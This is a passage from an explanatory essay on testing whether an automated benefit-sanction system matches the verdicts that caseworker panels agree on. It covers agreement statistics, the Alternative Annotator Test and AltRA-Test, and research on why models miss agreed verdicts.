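If nine out of ten caseworkers would excuse a claimant, a panel of three will be unanimous about 73 percent of the time and a panel of ten about 35 percent of the time. A larger panel is more likely to include somebody who sees the case differently or misreads a date.

In a 1974 sentencing experiment, between 39 and 49 judges sentenced each of 20 representative defendants, and in 16 cases they did not all agree on whether to send the person to prison. The sentences also varied widely, in one case from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. But in four of the 16 cases, no more than five judges disagreed with the rest about prison. In one of these, at least 40 of 45 judges chose prison, so three judges picked at random would all have chosen it at least about 70 percent of the time.

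A small panel has the opposite weakness, because its members can agree by chance. If the three caseworkers in the first office answered at random, finding good reason 60 percent of the time, they would still be unanimous in about 280 of the 1,000 cases. They actually agreed in 700, but some of those agreements were probably due to chance. One simple explanation that fits all the office's figures is that 600 cases are clear and 400 are toss-ups. Three people tossing coins all get the same result a quarter of the time, so the toss-ups would produce 300 split cases and 100 chance agreements.

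A fourth caseworker would then contradict about 50 of the 700 agreed verdicts, more than the 35 that the system contradicted. If the hard cases lean towards one answer, the number is higher but still below 80. These figures assume that the fourth caseworker resembles the other three and all four judge independently. The office can find the real number by asking a fourth caseworker to judge the same cases.

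Another way to test agreement is to ask the same people again. Pathologists who re-examined breast tissue after six months repeated their diagnosis in 92 percent of invasive cancers but only 53 percent of benign samples with atypia (abnormal-looking cells), according to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. If experts change their minds this often about atypia, one unanimous verdict on such a sample is weak evidence that they would agree again.

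### Unanimity, majority vote and discussion

If three people reach the same verdict separately, the office has some reason to think that the facts of the case led them to it. The office can therefore count a system's contradiction of a verdict as a miss only if the people who reached that verdict were unanimous and judged the case independently.

When a verdict is only a majority one, at least one competent person reached the opposite conclusion, so a system that contradicts the majority may only be doing what a member of staff did. Majority verdicts can still support claims about averages, such as that a system sides with the majority less often than caseworkers do.

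Discussion can correct oversights. If one caseworker missed the letter about Ada's electricity, a colleague can point it out. But a confident senior colleague can also talk two others out of a sound verdict, and the final record will look unanimous either way. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes a good way to handle this. Three experts diagnosed every sample separately, then settled the cases on which they differed through a Delphi process, a structured exchange of opinions in several rounds. Keeping the initial answers makes it possible to tell which verdicts people agreed on only after persuasion.

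People who settle cases together may still judge differently when alone. Judges in the Eastern District of New York used to discuss sentences in councils before imposing them. When they sentenced alone in a 1974 experiment, they differed so much that Partridge and Eldridge doubted whether councils create a common approach. A verdict reached by discussion can guide future cases, but it does not show that competent people would reach it on their own.

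### How often people agree in sensitive settings

US asylum judges have a reputation for disagreeing. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study, found that between 2000 and 2004 one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Auerbach and Sobel object that grant rates alone do not show how often judges agree. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on all of them or on none. We can also infer little about a typical pair of judges from the most extreme pair in a court.

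Only one judge decides each case, so Auerbach and Sobel had to estimate how often a second judge would have reached the same result. They used 92,218 applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. The rate of agreement lies between 62.7 and 88.4 percent, depending on how judges respond to evidence missing from the records. Their preferred estimate, 78.2 percent, assumes that this evidence matters as much as recorded facts such as nationality and language.

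This figure is close to the benefit office's 80 percent, but it doesn't measure only agreement between verdicts, because Auerbach and Sobel counted every application that did not end in asylum as the same outcome. Judges denied only about 10 percent of applications, while applicants withdrew or abandoned 24 percent and another 36 percent ended in other ways.

In the Swiss disability research, Kunz and colleagues measured agreement directly by having four psychiatrists independently assess each real claimant, one in an interview and three from a video of it. The psychiatrists rated capacity for suitable alternative work from 0 (cannot work at all) to 100 (can work full time). In a first study of 30 claimants, 61.6 percent of pairs of ratings were within 25 points of each other, and five claimants received both a 0 and a 100. On average the psychiatrists still rated their certainty above 7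 out of 10.

After more intensive training, 73.6 percent of pairs in a second study were within 25 points, and no claimant received both extremes. However, the psychiatrists were no better at telling more capable claimants from less capable ones. Their ratings had bunched together, which raises agreement just as the second benefit office's leniency does. The two studies also used partly different claimants and did not assign psychiatrists to the training at random, so the training may not explain all of the increase in agreement.

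In medicine, agreement depends heavily on the type of case. The pathologist Andrew Beck reports in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) a study that found 96 percent agreement on invasive breast cancer and 48 percent on benign samples with atypia. A single agreement rate for reading biopsies would hide this difference. An office should likewise measure agreement on forgotten appointments separately from agreement on, for example, disputed medical excuses.

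### Agreement that misleads

A panel can satisfy the definition, or seem to, without giving an office what it needs. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation, the work of labelling examples to train and test AI, and describes several ways this happens. It argues that the "ground truth" in many datasets depends partly on how developers recruit, pay and instruct the people who label the data.

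Suppose first that everyone on the panel comes from one social group. Three caseworkers who have never struggled to pay a bill might all reject Ada's excuse, sincerely and independently. In one experiment that Munir and colleagues cite, changing the make-up of a jury changed 14 percent of verdicts on whether online comments were toxic. The other 86 percent stayed the same, which suggests that many verdicts don't depend on who is on the panel. An office can check by giving the same files to a second panel of people from different backgrounds and keeping only the verdicts that both panels reach.

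Annotators may also agree because they are all following a guideline that none of them endorses. If the guideline states that forgetting is never a good reason, their agreement shows that they applied it, not that the excuse was unreasonable. That is enough if the office only wants to know whether a case falls under the guideline. Pay can have a similar effect. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the client wants because they might not be paid if they answer honestly.

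Experts who learned the same mistake will also agree on it. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing officials with their peers cannot detect a fault they all share. Similarity among judges can also inflate agreement among language models. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five models to classify whether later research had answered certain scientific questions. The two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while leading models agreed with each other at 0.60. The models' agreement alone would have made the classification seem far more reliable than it was. An office needs someone trained elsewhere to expose an error its staff share.

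Copying breaks the definition, but it may not show in the figures. If the third caseworker in the first office copied the second every time, the office would count 800 agreed verdicts instead of 700. Kappa would rise from 0.58 to 0.72, from "moderate" to "substantial", although one fewer caseworker would be judging independently. Munir and colleagues report that workers who check a machine's suggestions also tend to confirm plausible ones, so a panel that sees the system's output before judging cannot test it fairly.

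Munir and colleagues also criticise majority voting because it erases minority views, and note that developers can raise kappa or alpha by removing annotators who disagree. Requiring unanimity avoids the first problem, since a single dissenter makes a case count as split, but it makes removing dissenters even more tempting. Their review covers only seven conferences, leaves out journals and does not measure how often apparent consensus is false. Much of its evidence concerns online annotators, whose incentives differ from those of salaried caseworkers.

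### Who should sit on the panel

Panel members need to understand the standard and the circumstances they are judging. Seniority is not enough, since Partridge and Eldridge found great disparity among experienced judges too. Competence can also vary with the type of case. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports that generalists agreed well with a specialist on some serious lesions but little on certain others, so a generalist might be qualified for one panel but not another.

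Munir and colleagues want lived experience to count as expertise. They cite research in which people who had lived through a situation labelled material about it more accurately than paid crowd workers did. In other research, professionals overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. This is a good argument for including welfare advisers or former claimants alongside caseworkers and tribunal members when judging missed appointments. All of them would need to know the legal standard, because a person can sympathise with a claimant who had no good reason, in the legal sense, for missing an appointment.

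The office should set the qualifications before it sees any verdicts, then draw members at random from everyone who meets them. Kunz and colleagues assigned video raters to claimants at random, partly to avoid repeatedly grouping the same people. An office that removes a member for dissenting too often is choosing its agreed verdicts itself. It may exclude someone who did not read the files, but it should be able to prove this without citing the dissent.

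### Whether enough verdicts are agreed

On some questions, people agree too rarely for their shared verdicts to be a useful test. In Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), a follow-up to the Swiss research, psychiatrists who gave claimants identical scores for their functional limitations put their remaining capacity for work anywhere between 5 and 100 percent. An office that wanted to automate such ratings would have few agreed verdicts to test a system against. Because competent people disagree so widely on these ratings, the office would also have no basis for claiming that the system judges as they do.

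The objection is weaker elsewhere. The first benefit office has 700 agreed verdicts, far more than the 280 that chance would produce, and 250 of them are penalties. A low rate of agreement need not prevent a test either, if the office can collect enough agreed verdicts. If only a fifth of cases produced agreement, 5,000 files would yield 1,000 agreed verdicts, although more of these would be due to chance.

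Collecting agreed verdicts of one kind takes a lot of work when that kind is rare. The second office has 880 agreed verdicts, but only 10 of them are penalties. To collect 100 agreed penalties, its three caseworkers would each have to read about 10,000 files.

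## How to test whether a system matches the verdicts on new cases

Developers use held-out testing to check whether a system matches the panel. They set some cases aside before training, run the finished system on them and compare its verdicts with the panel's. The invented benefit office did this with its 1,000 files.

### Why success on old cases may not carry over

A learning algorithm can memorize its examples. It will then reproduce every verdict in the training files, including the mistaken ones, and may still do badly on a new file. Memorization can also inflate test scores even when none of the test files were used in training. If a claimant has missed five appointments and the developers trained the system on four of his files, it may get the fifth right because it has memorized his name or address. Developers should therefore put all of one person's files in either the training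 set or the test set.

It is harder to know which cases are new to a large language model, because developers train these models on much of the internet. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) acknowledge that the models they tested may have been trained on some of the public datasets they used. A benefit office has an advantage because its files are private. But it should not test a language model on Ada and Jeremy, because the British guidance that describes them is public and may well be in the model's training data.

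A test also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose they try twenty systems, none of them good enough, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The office should use one set of files to choose among systems and prompts, and keep another set untouched until it has chosen.

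Even a clean test only measures how the system performs on a mix of cases like the one in the sample. Suppose that 100 of the office's 700 agreed verdicts concern claimants in debt, and that the system contradicts 20 of these and 15 of the other 600. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent. In a town where a factory has closed and half of the agreed verdicts concern debt, the same system would contradict about 11 percent of them. Its miss rate for each kind of case would be unchanged, but debt cases, which it handles worse, would make up a larger share.

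A change in the rules can make old verdicts useless as a test. After the Australian Parliament changed the law on cancelling payments, a test on earlier files would still have shown the cancellation software working correctly, because it applied the old law correctly. When a rule changes, the office needs verdicts from a panel that has applied the new rule.

It therefore makes sense to hold out cases by date and place, for example by training a system on older files from some offices and testing it on later files from others. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing the system separately in each setting and reporting how many settings it passed in. When they tested language models on pictures of skin lesions, the models did well at judging colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that an average can conceal.

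### What a headline score hides

The vendor's figure of 90.5 percent combines a 95 percent score on the agreed verdicts with an 80 percent score on the split cases, but many other combinations produce the same average. The table compares the office's system with the two extremes.

| | Fewest possible misses | The office's system | Most possible misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed verdicts matched, out of 700 | 700 | 665 | 605 |
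| Majority verdicts matched in split cases, out of 300 | 205 | 240 | 300 |
| Headline score | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Misses per 40,000 cases | 0 | 1,400 | 3,800 |

A buyer who knows only the headline score cannot tell the system that never contradicts a unanimous panel from the one that does so 3,800 times a year.

The 5 percent miss rate is also an average over two kinds of case. Where people agreed that the claimant had a good reason, the system got 28 of 450 cases wrong, or 6.2 percent. Where they agreed that the claimant had no good reason, it got 7 of 250 wrong, or 2.8 percent. Claimants whom everyone would excuse are therefore more than twice as likely to get the wrong verdict as those everyone would penalise.

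### The Alternative Annotator Test

These figures describe the system's mistakes, but they do not settle whether it is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues faced a similar problem in research, where language models increasingly label data in place of human annotators. They found no accepted standard for how closely a model has to agree with people. Their solution, the Alternative Annotator Test, compares the model with each annotator by measuring how well each of them agrees with the rest of the group. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 cases are often enough. In the benefit office it would work like this:

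1. Leave out one caseworker.
2. On each file, give that caseworker a score equal to the share of her colleagues who reached the same verdict. With two colleagues, the score is 0, 0.5 or 1. Score the system against the same two colleagues.
3. Calculate two advantage probabilities. The system's is the share of files on which it scores at least as high as the caseworker, and hers is the share on which she scores at least as high as the system. A tie counts for both, so the two can add up to more than 1.
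4. Subtract a margin from the caseworker's probability, to reflect the higher cost of human work. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the system's probability is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every caseworker and correct for the number of tests, since each extra test is another chance to succeed by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which suits tests that depend on one another, as these do because they share the same verdicts.
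6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of caseworkers against whom the system succeeded. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The next table shows the results of the first three steps for the office's files. Each caseworker is the lone dissenter in 100 of the 300 split cases. We assume that the system gives the majority's verdict 80 percent of the time whoever dissents, so the figures are the same for all three caseworkers.

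| Type of file | Files | System scores at least as high | Caseworker scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree and the system matches them | 665 | 665 | 665 |
| All three agree and the system contradicts them | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Her two colleagues disagree with each other | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| She dissents and the system agrees with her colleagues | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| She dissents and the system agrees with her | 20 | 20 | 20 |
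| Total | 1,000 | 965 | 920 |

The system's advantage probability is 0.965 and each caseworker's is 0.920. With a margin of zero, the gap of 0.045 is about four times its standard error, so it easily remains significant after the correction. The system beats all three caseworkers, which gives it a winning rate of 1, and it passes even though it has overruled 35 unanimous panels.

The system passes because the test lets success on split cases make up for errors. The system does worse than a caseworker on 35 files and better on 80, and in all 80 she disagreed with both colleagues. Calderon and colleagues prove that on tasks like this one, a model that always gave the majority's verdict would get the highest possible score. That is a sensible target for a researcher who needs one label per item. But a claimant who loses money against the view of all three caseworkers gains nothing from the system's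 good record on cases where they disagree.

The margin can affect the result more than the system does. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin when a model replaces better-qualified people: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most and are the most reliable. If the office treated its caseworkers as experts, a system with the same record on split cases could contradict 240 of the 700 agreed verdicts, more than a third, and still pass. In the researchers' analysis of four models, all of them failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and nearly all passed with a margin above 0.3.

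Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the user can justify, and list the harm from mistakes among the relevant considerations. They also say that high-stakes fields could require a higher winning rate. An office that cuts people's income would struggle to justify a margin above zero, since it keeps the savings while claimants suffer from the mistakes.

Another problem is that when verdicts are lopsided, a program can pass by always giving the more common one. In the second invented office, where each caseworker finds good reason in 950 of 1,000 cases, a program could excuse everybody without processing any files. Its advantage probability would be 0.99, against 0.96 for each caseworker, so it would pass with the margin set to zero. If the verdicts were reversed, a program that penalised everybody would pass. Calderon and colleagues recognize this flaw and propose giving more weight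 to cases with rare verdicts. With that change and the margin still at zero, the program that excuses everybody would fail.

A pass is also weaker evidence when it comes from trying many configurations. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. They tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 language models, with a margin of 0.15, and found that models passed on 90 of 103 marking criteria. A criterion counted as passed if the best of many combinations passed, but a university would have to choose a combination before marking new answers. Baumartz and colleagues also caution that agreement with human markers does not show that the marks are valid.

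### Finding a fair human baseline

Caseworkers make mistakes too, as the office may point out, but it cannot measure those mistakes with the 700 agreed verdicts. A case is in that group only because all three caseworkers gave the same answer, so each of them automatically scores 100 percent on it. Comparing the system's 95 percent with that score would be unfair to the system.

The same difficulty arises with averages. In *LongWebBench* (2026), three people scored web pages. Each person's scores had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with the average of all three, but only 0.78 to 0.85 with another person's scores. Each person looks more reliable when compared with the average partly because the average includes their own scores.

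A comparison can also make the system look better than it is. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), an AI agent's ratings of scientific figures fell within one point of the average human rating 93.4 percent of the time, while two people's ratings fell within one point of each other only 71.5 percent of the time. The average is easier to match because averaging removes some of the quirks of individual raters. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns against treating such results as superhuman.

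The same problem arises in the benefit office. Its system agrees with the majority in 90.5 percent of cases, while two caseworkers agree with each other in 80 percent. For a fair comparison, the office should measure how often the system agrees with a single caseworker. That rate averages 84.5 percent, so the system is still ahead, but by 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.5.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently labelled 168 images that an automated judge had also scored. The judge's agreement (kappa) with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurements more reliable. However, the people agreed only moderately with each other, so a judge that matches a typical member of the group still often disagrees with the others.

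To get closer to clear cases, the office could take the files on which two caseworkers agree and check the third one's verdict. Each pair agrees on 800 files, consisting of the 700 unanimous ones and the 100 split cases in which the third caseworker dissents. The third caseworker therefore disagrees with the pair in 12.5 percent of these files. The system disagrees with the pair in 55, or about 6.9 percent, if it again matches the majority in 80 percent of split cases, whoever dissents. The system does better than the staff on this measure, but the measure includes 100 files on which a competent person disagreed, so it does not show how a person would do on the 700 where nobody did.

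A fourth caseworker can supply this missing baseline. She should come from the same pool as the other three and read all 1,000 files without seeing anyone's verdicts or knowing which cases were unanimous. Neither she nor the system helped decide which verdicts count as agreed, so the office can fairly compare how many of those verdicts each contradicts.

The estimate of 600 clear cases and 400 toss-ups implies that she will contradict about 50 of the 700 agreed verdicts. If she does, the system, with 35, has fewer misses than an ordinary member of staff. This is possible. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, notes that researchers can no longer assume that human agreement sets the upper limit for machines. But the gap between 50 and 35 could also be due to chance. If she and the system were equally reliable and contradicted the panel in entirely different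 files, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. She may also be unusually careless or strict, so it would be better to share the files among several fresh caseworkers picked at random.

Her verdicts on the 35 cases the system missed are especially useful because they show whether a competent person would make the same mistakes. If all the misses fall among the 100 or so toss-ups on which the panel happened to agree, she will agree with the system on about half of them, and the system's mistakes are mostly ones a competent person could make. If they all fall among the clear cases, she will agree with the panel every time. The system would then be making mistakes that the staff do not make, even though it makes fewer in total than she does.

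### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to judge all the cases, which is impractical when many caseworkers each have time for only a few files. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It measures how a panel's agreement changes when the system replaces one of its members.

A computer draws a random sample of the cases, in which the same case can appear more than once. For each case, it picks a panel of three human verdicts, then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the system's verdict. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The system passes if, in at least about 95 percent of the rounds, the mixed panels' alpha plus a margin is higher than the human panels' alpha.

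The margin adapts to how much people disagree. With panels of three, it is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panels)

The system may therefore increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.9, the margin is 0.01, and if their alpha is 0.3, the margin is 0.07. Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulated annotators with known error rates. With 200 cases, the test accepted 98 percent of the simulated models that were more accurate than the people, and about 1 percent of those that were less accurate.

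In the first benefit office, the caseworkers' alpha is 0.58, which gives a margin of about 0.04. Replacing one of them with the system raises alpha to about 0.65, so the system passes this test as well. Its 35 misses add disagreement to cases where the caseworkers agreed, but it removes more by usually giving the majority's verdict in split cases. Ignoring sampling error, a system with the same record on split cases could contradict about 110 agreed verdicts before failing the test. That limit is much stricter than the 240 the earlier test would allow with its margin for experts, but it is still about one agreed verdict in six.

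AltRA-Test is better at rejecting the program that excuses everybody. In the second office, adding that program to the panel would cut alpha from 0.16 to about 0.07, and the program would narrowly fail. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in most runs when human alpha was below 0.05, because the people were then answering almost at random too.

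Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every kind of material, so they tested 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. When they prompted the models to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 pairs, or 35 percent. Counting each model's best prompting method on each dataset raised the number to 95, or 47 percent. The lower figure is the safer guide for an office, because the test's mathematical guarantee assumes that the user chooses the model and the prompt independently of the test cases.

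Success depended mostly on the task. All 11 models that rated restaurant reviews passed, but none passed when rating the severity of hate speech, the persuasiveness of an argument, or the intensity of loneliness expressed in a text. People agreed on loneliness with an alpha of 0.90, but the best mixed panel using the step-by-step prompt reached only 0.61. Strong agreement among people therefore does not mean that a model can easily reproduce their verdicts, although some models passed on a photo-classification task where people's alpha was 0.88.

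Those photographs have known labels, so Omar and colleagues could also compare the test's results with the models' accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where the answer is a matter of fact, but nobody can run the same check on whether an excuse was reasonable. The test also cannot detect errors that a model shares with the people on the panel.

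An office's choice of test can also change the result. Omar and colleagues could run both AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test on nine datasets. With a margin of 0.1 for the older test, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 comparisons. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. An office should therefore choose its test before it sees any results.

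### From labelling data to deciding about people

Both tests were designed for researchers who want to label data. In a typical example, *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students labelled 74 questions of one type and 72 of another, and the Alternative Annotator Test supported using a language model as the judge in their place. If such a model mislabels a few questions, the study's averages hardly change. But a wrong benefit decision can leave a claimant unable to pay rent, even if the system decides other claimants' cases correctly.

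In their standard form, the tests count all mistakes equally, however serious they are. The office's system wrongly penalises 28 people and wrongly excuses 7. If these figures were reversed, the advantage probabilities would still be 0.965 and 0.920, although far fewer people would wrongly lose money. Calderon and colleagues let users change the scoring, so an office could give wrongful penalties more weight. It would first have to make a judgment that cannot be settled by a statistical test, about how many wrongful excusals are as bad as one wrongful penalty.

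Overall results can also hide a poor match with some groups. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset in which 123 people had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when the researchers drew panels from all 123 people. When they ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, three of the four models narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. Those groups were made up of the people making the judgments, but a benefit office would also need to divide its results by the people being judged, for example to see whether the system misses more valid excuses from claimants who write in poor English.

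Neither test shows why the system reached its verdict. A system can reach the panel's verdict because of a fact that should not matter, and it will score as well as one that relied on the right fact. To check for this, the office could ask the caseworkers to record which facts decided each case, then change only those facts and have both the panel and the system judge the new version. For example, without her money troubles, Ada simply forgot an appointment, much like Jeremy. If the panel now finds that she had no good reason for missing it but the system still excuses her, the system's original verdict was right for some other reason, which may be missing from the next claimant's file.

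## Why systems miss verdicts that people agree on

A test can show how many agreed verdicts a system contradicts without showing why. The office also needs to know why, because a better model removes some causes, while others remain until the office changes its labels, forms or procedures. Researchers have found several causes. Developers may train a system on labels that record answers to a different question, or the system may follow cues that merely accompany the right answer. The file may lack a fact that a person would have asked for. A system may also change its verdict when the same case is worded differently, or misread the file, especially if it contains images.

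### Labels that record facts instead of verdicts

To build software that enforces a dress code, a developer needs labelled examples. One cheap way to get them is to ask people whether each outfit shows a lot of skin, and then count every outfit that does as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this gives different results from asking people whether the outfit breaks the rule, even though the two methods should logically agree.

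The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty workers looked at each item and said which of the three features it had, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a worker found any of the features. Another twenty workers read the code and said whether the item broke it.

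Workers reported the features more often than they judged the rule broken. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It persisted when the researchers told the first group what the questions were about, for example whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, might harm someone.

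The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the workers' direct verdicts as the right answers. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to call an innocent item a violation. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding random errors to 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or from removing 50 to 95 percent of the data. For forum comments, using verdicts as labels improved accuracy by about 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by about 2.1 percent.

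A benefit office could easily make the same mistake. It might pay people to record whether each claimant knew about the appointment and whether anything physically prevented them from attending, then conclude that anyone who knew and could have come had no good reason for missing it. That would penalise Ada, although a caseworker who considered her whole situation would excuse her.

However, this experiment explains errors in disputed cases better than errors in cases where people agree. Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contentious if at least 20 percent of the workers who answered the factual questions disagreed with the rest. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 38 percent of all meals, but on 63 percent of the contentious ones. For uncontentious forum comments the figure was about 5 percent, roughly what this kind of statistical test could flag by chance. If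 three caseworkers readily agree about a claimant, the type of label probably matters less than when they disagree.

### The same problem in language models

An office that uses a large language model can put the rule in the prompt, so it may not need to collect labels for training. But a similar problem can arise if the prompt only describes what the rule prohibits. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

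Given only short descriptions of the prohibited content, the models flagged many more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and brought the strongest open models closer to the human rate. This resembles the 2023 result, because a description covers only what to look for, and the exceptions add when it is acceptable. But Majumdar and colleagues varied how much guidance the models received, not whether they were asked about a fact or a violation, so they did not test the original effect directly.

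Detailed instructions did not remove the errors. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.5, found two thirds of the posts people considered unsafe, but people considered 45 percent of the posts it flagged to be safe. These percentages are imprecise because people considered only about 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe.

Training on labels made for another purpose can also cause errors that new instructions do not fully correct. Meta trained Llama Guard to detect unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies. Majumdar and colleagues ran it on 1,000 posts from verified organizations, none of which people considered unsafe, and it flagged 15 percent of them. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it still flagged 4.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the general model Meta had built it from.

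Language models were more lenient than people in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025), which compared five models with the verdicts on 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that, in experiments on rule violations, both a rule's wording and its purpose influenced models' judgments, as they do people's. An office therefore cannot assume that its system is too harsh and simply adjust for it.

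### Cues that accompany the right answer

Even a cruder shortcut than the essay grader's reliance on vocabulary can agree with people fairly often. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) wrote 156 short scenarios in which an AI assistant must either carry out an action for a user, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students independently labelled all the scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on 7.

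After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that searches the text for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. Where the students had a majority answer, the rule matched it 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten language models in the study did.

The keyword rule did poorly on matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the assistant to clean up generated files in a folder. The assistant would move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it, in one version and delete it permanently in the other. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19 percent). The models became less willing to act, as the design intended, in 46 to 71 percent of the pairs, so they were responding to more than a list of words.

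Another check suggests that models respond to an action's consequences as well as to alarming language. Pochampally varied both the wording of the action, such as "permanently delete" instead of "remove", and the importance of the file, such as a disposable cache file or a thesis. In all six groups of scenarios, the real consequences affected the models' decisions at least as much as the wording did.

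The models could still give one feature far more weight than people do. That feature was whether an action went beyond the request, as when a user asked only for a review of the calendar and the assistant proposed moving a meeting. In pairs of scenarios that differed in this way, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the action went beyond the request. The students were much more lenient, and a majority still approved the action in 8 of the 12 scenarios where it did.

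Individual words can have a similar effect. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that when a sentence contained expressions such as "must" or "ought to", models judged obligations to be stronger than people did. A letter saying that a claimant "must" attend could therefore influence a model more than it would a caseworker.

A model can also give the same verdict as people but for different stated reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon, 2026) compared people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority of people, but the moral grounds they gave differed systematically from those people gave. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

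### Facts that a person would ask for

Suppose Ada writes only "I forgot" on the form. A caseworker who phones her will hear about the electricity supplier and the three children. A system that uses only the form has little to distinguish her case from Jeremy's, so it cuts her payment.

An ordinary test would not count this as a miss. If the three caseworkers on the panel read the same form and cannot phone anyone, they may all find that she had no good reason, and the system will match them. To detect the problem, the office could let the panel make its usual enquiries on some cases while the system works from the form. It could also let panel members answer "I need to know more", and count that as an agreed answer when all three give it.

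Adjudicators often work with incomplete files. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which draws on a collaboration with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency, notes that claimants may not know which facts matter legally and that employers may allege misconduct without giving details. Part of an adjudicator's job is to recognize when there is too little information to decide.

Language models often answer even when they lack the facts or legal authority to do so. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models silently assumed values for missing facts and went on to answer 41.1 percent of the time. It also cites 2025 research that found little benefit from larger models and that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers removed the correct legal authority from a set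 of options and substituted a similar one from another case. Most models still chose a wrong authority, and the more expensive models were not reliably more cautious.

One reason is that there may be no sign that a fact is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts this with ambiguity, where the wording can show that a request has more than one meaning. "I forgot" is clear, but nothing in it suggests that the electricity supplier matters.

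Models do much better when a request plainly omits a necessary fact, as in twelve of Pochampally's scenarios. In one, the user asks the assistant to move "the final report", but two files have that name. All ten models asked for the missing information in all 600 trials, while only 8 of the 12 scenarios led a majority of the students to ask for it.

But in that test, asking for information was one of four available answers. In a separate experiment, Pochampally gave models the tools to carry out tasks themselves, and every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments, but ended only 4.2 percent of the tasks with a question to the user. The two experiments differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the results show that an office should test a system in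 the form in which it will run.

Asking also helps only if the model asks about the right thing and uses the reply. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, the model GLM-5.1 included 77 percent of the relevant facts in its memos but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking follow-up questions and checking facts. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) detected missing information fairly well from signals inside open models. They conclude that most of the remaining problem is how models use a clarification once they have it.

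### Different verdicts on the same case

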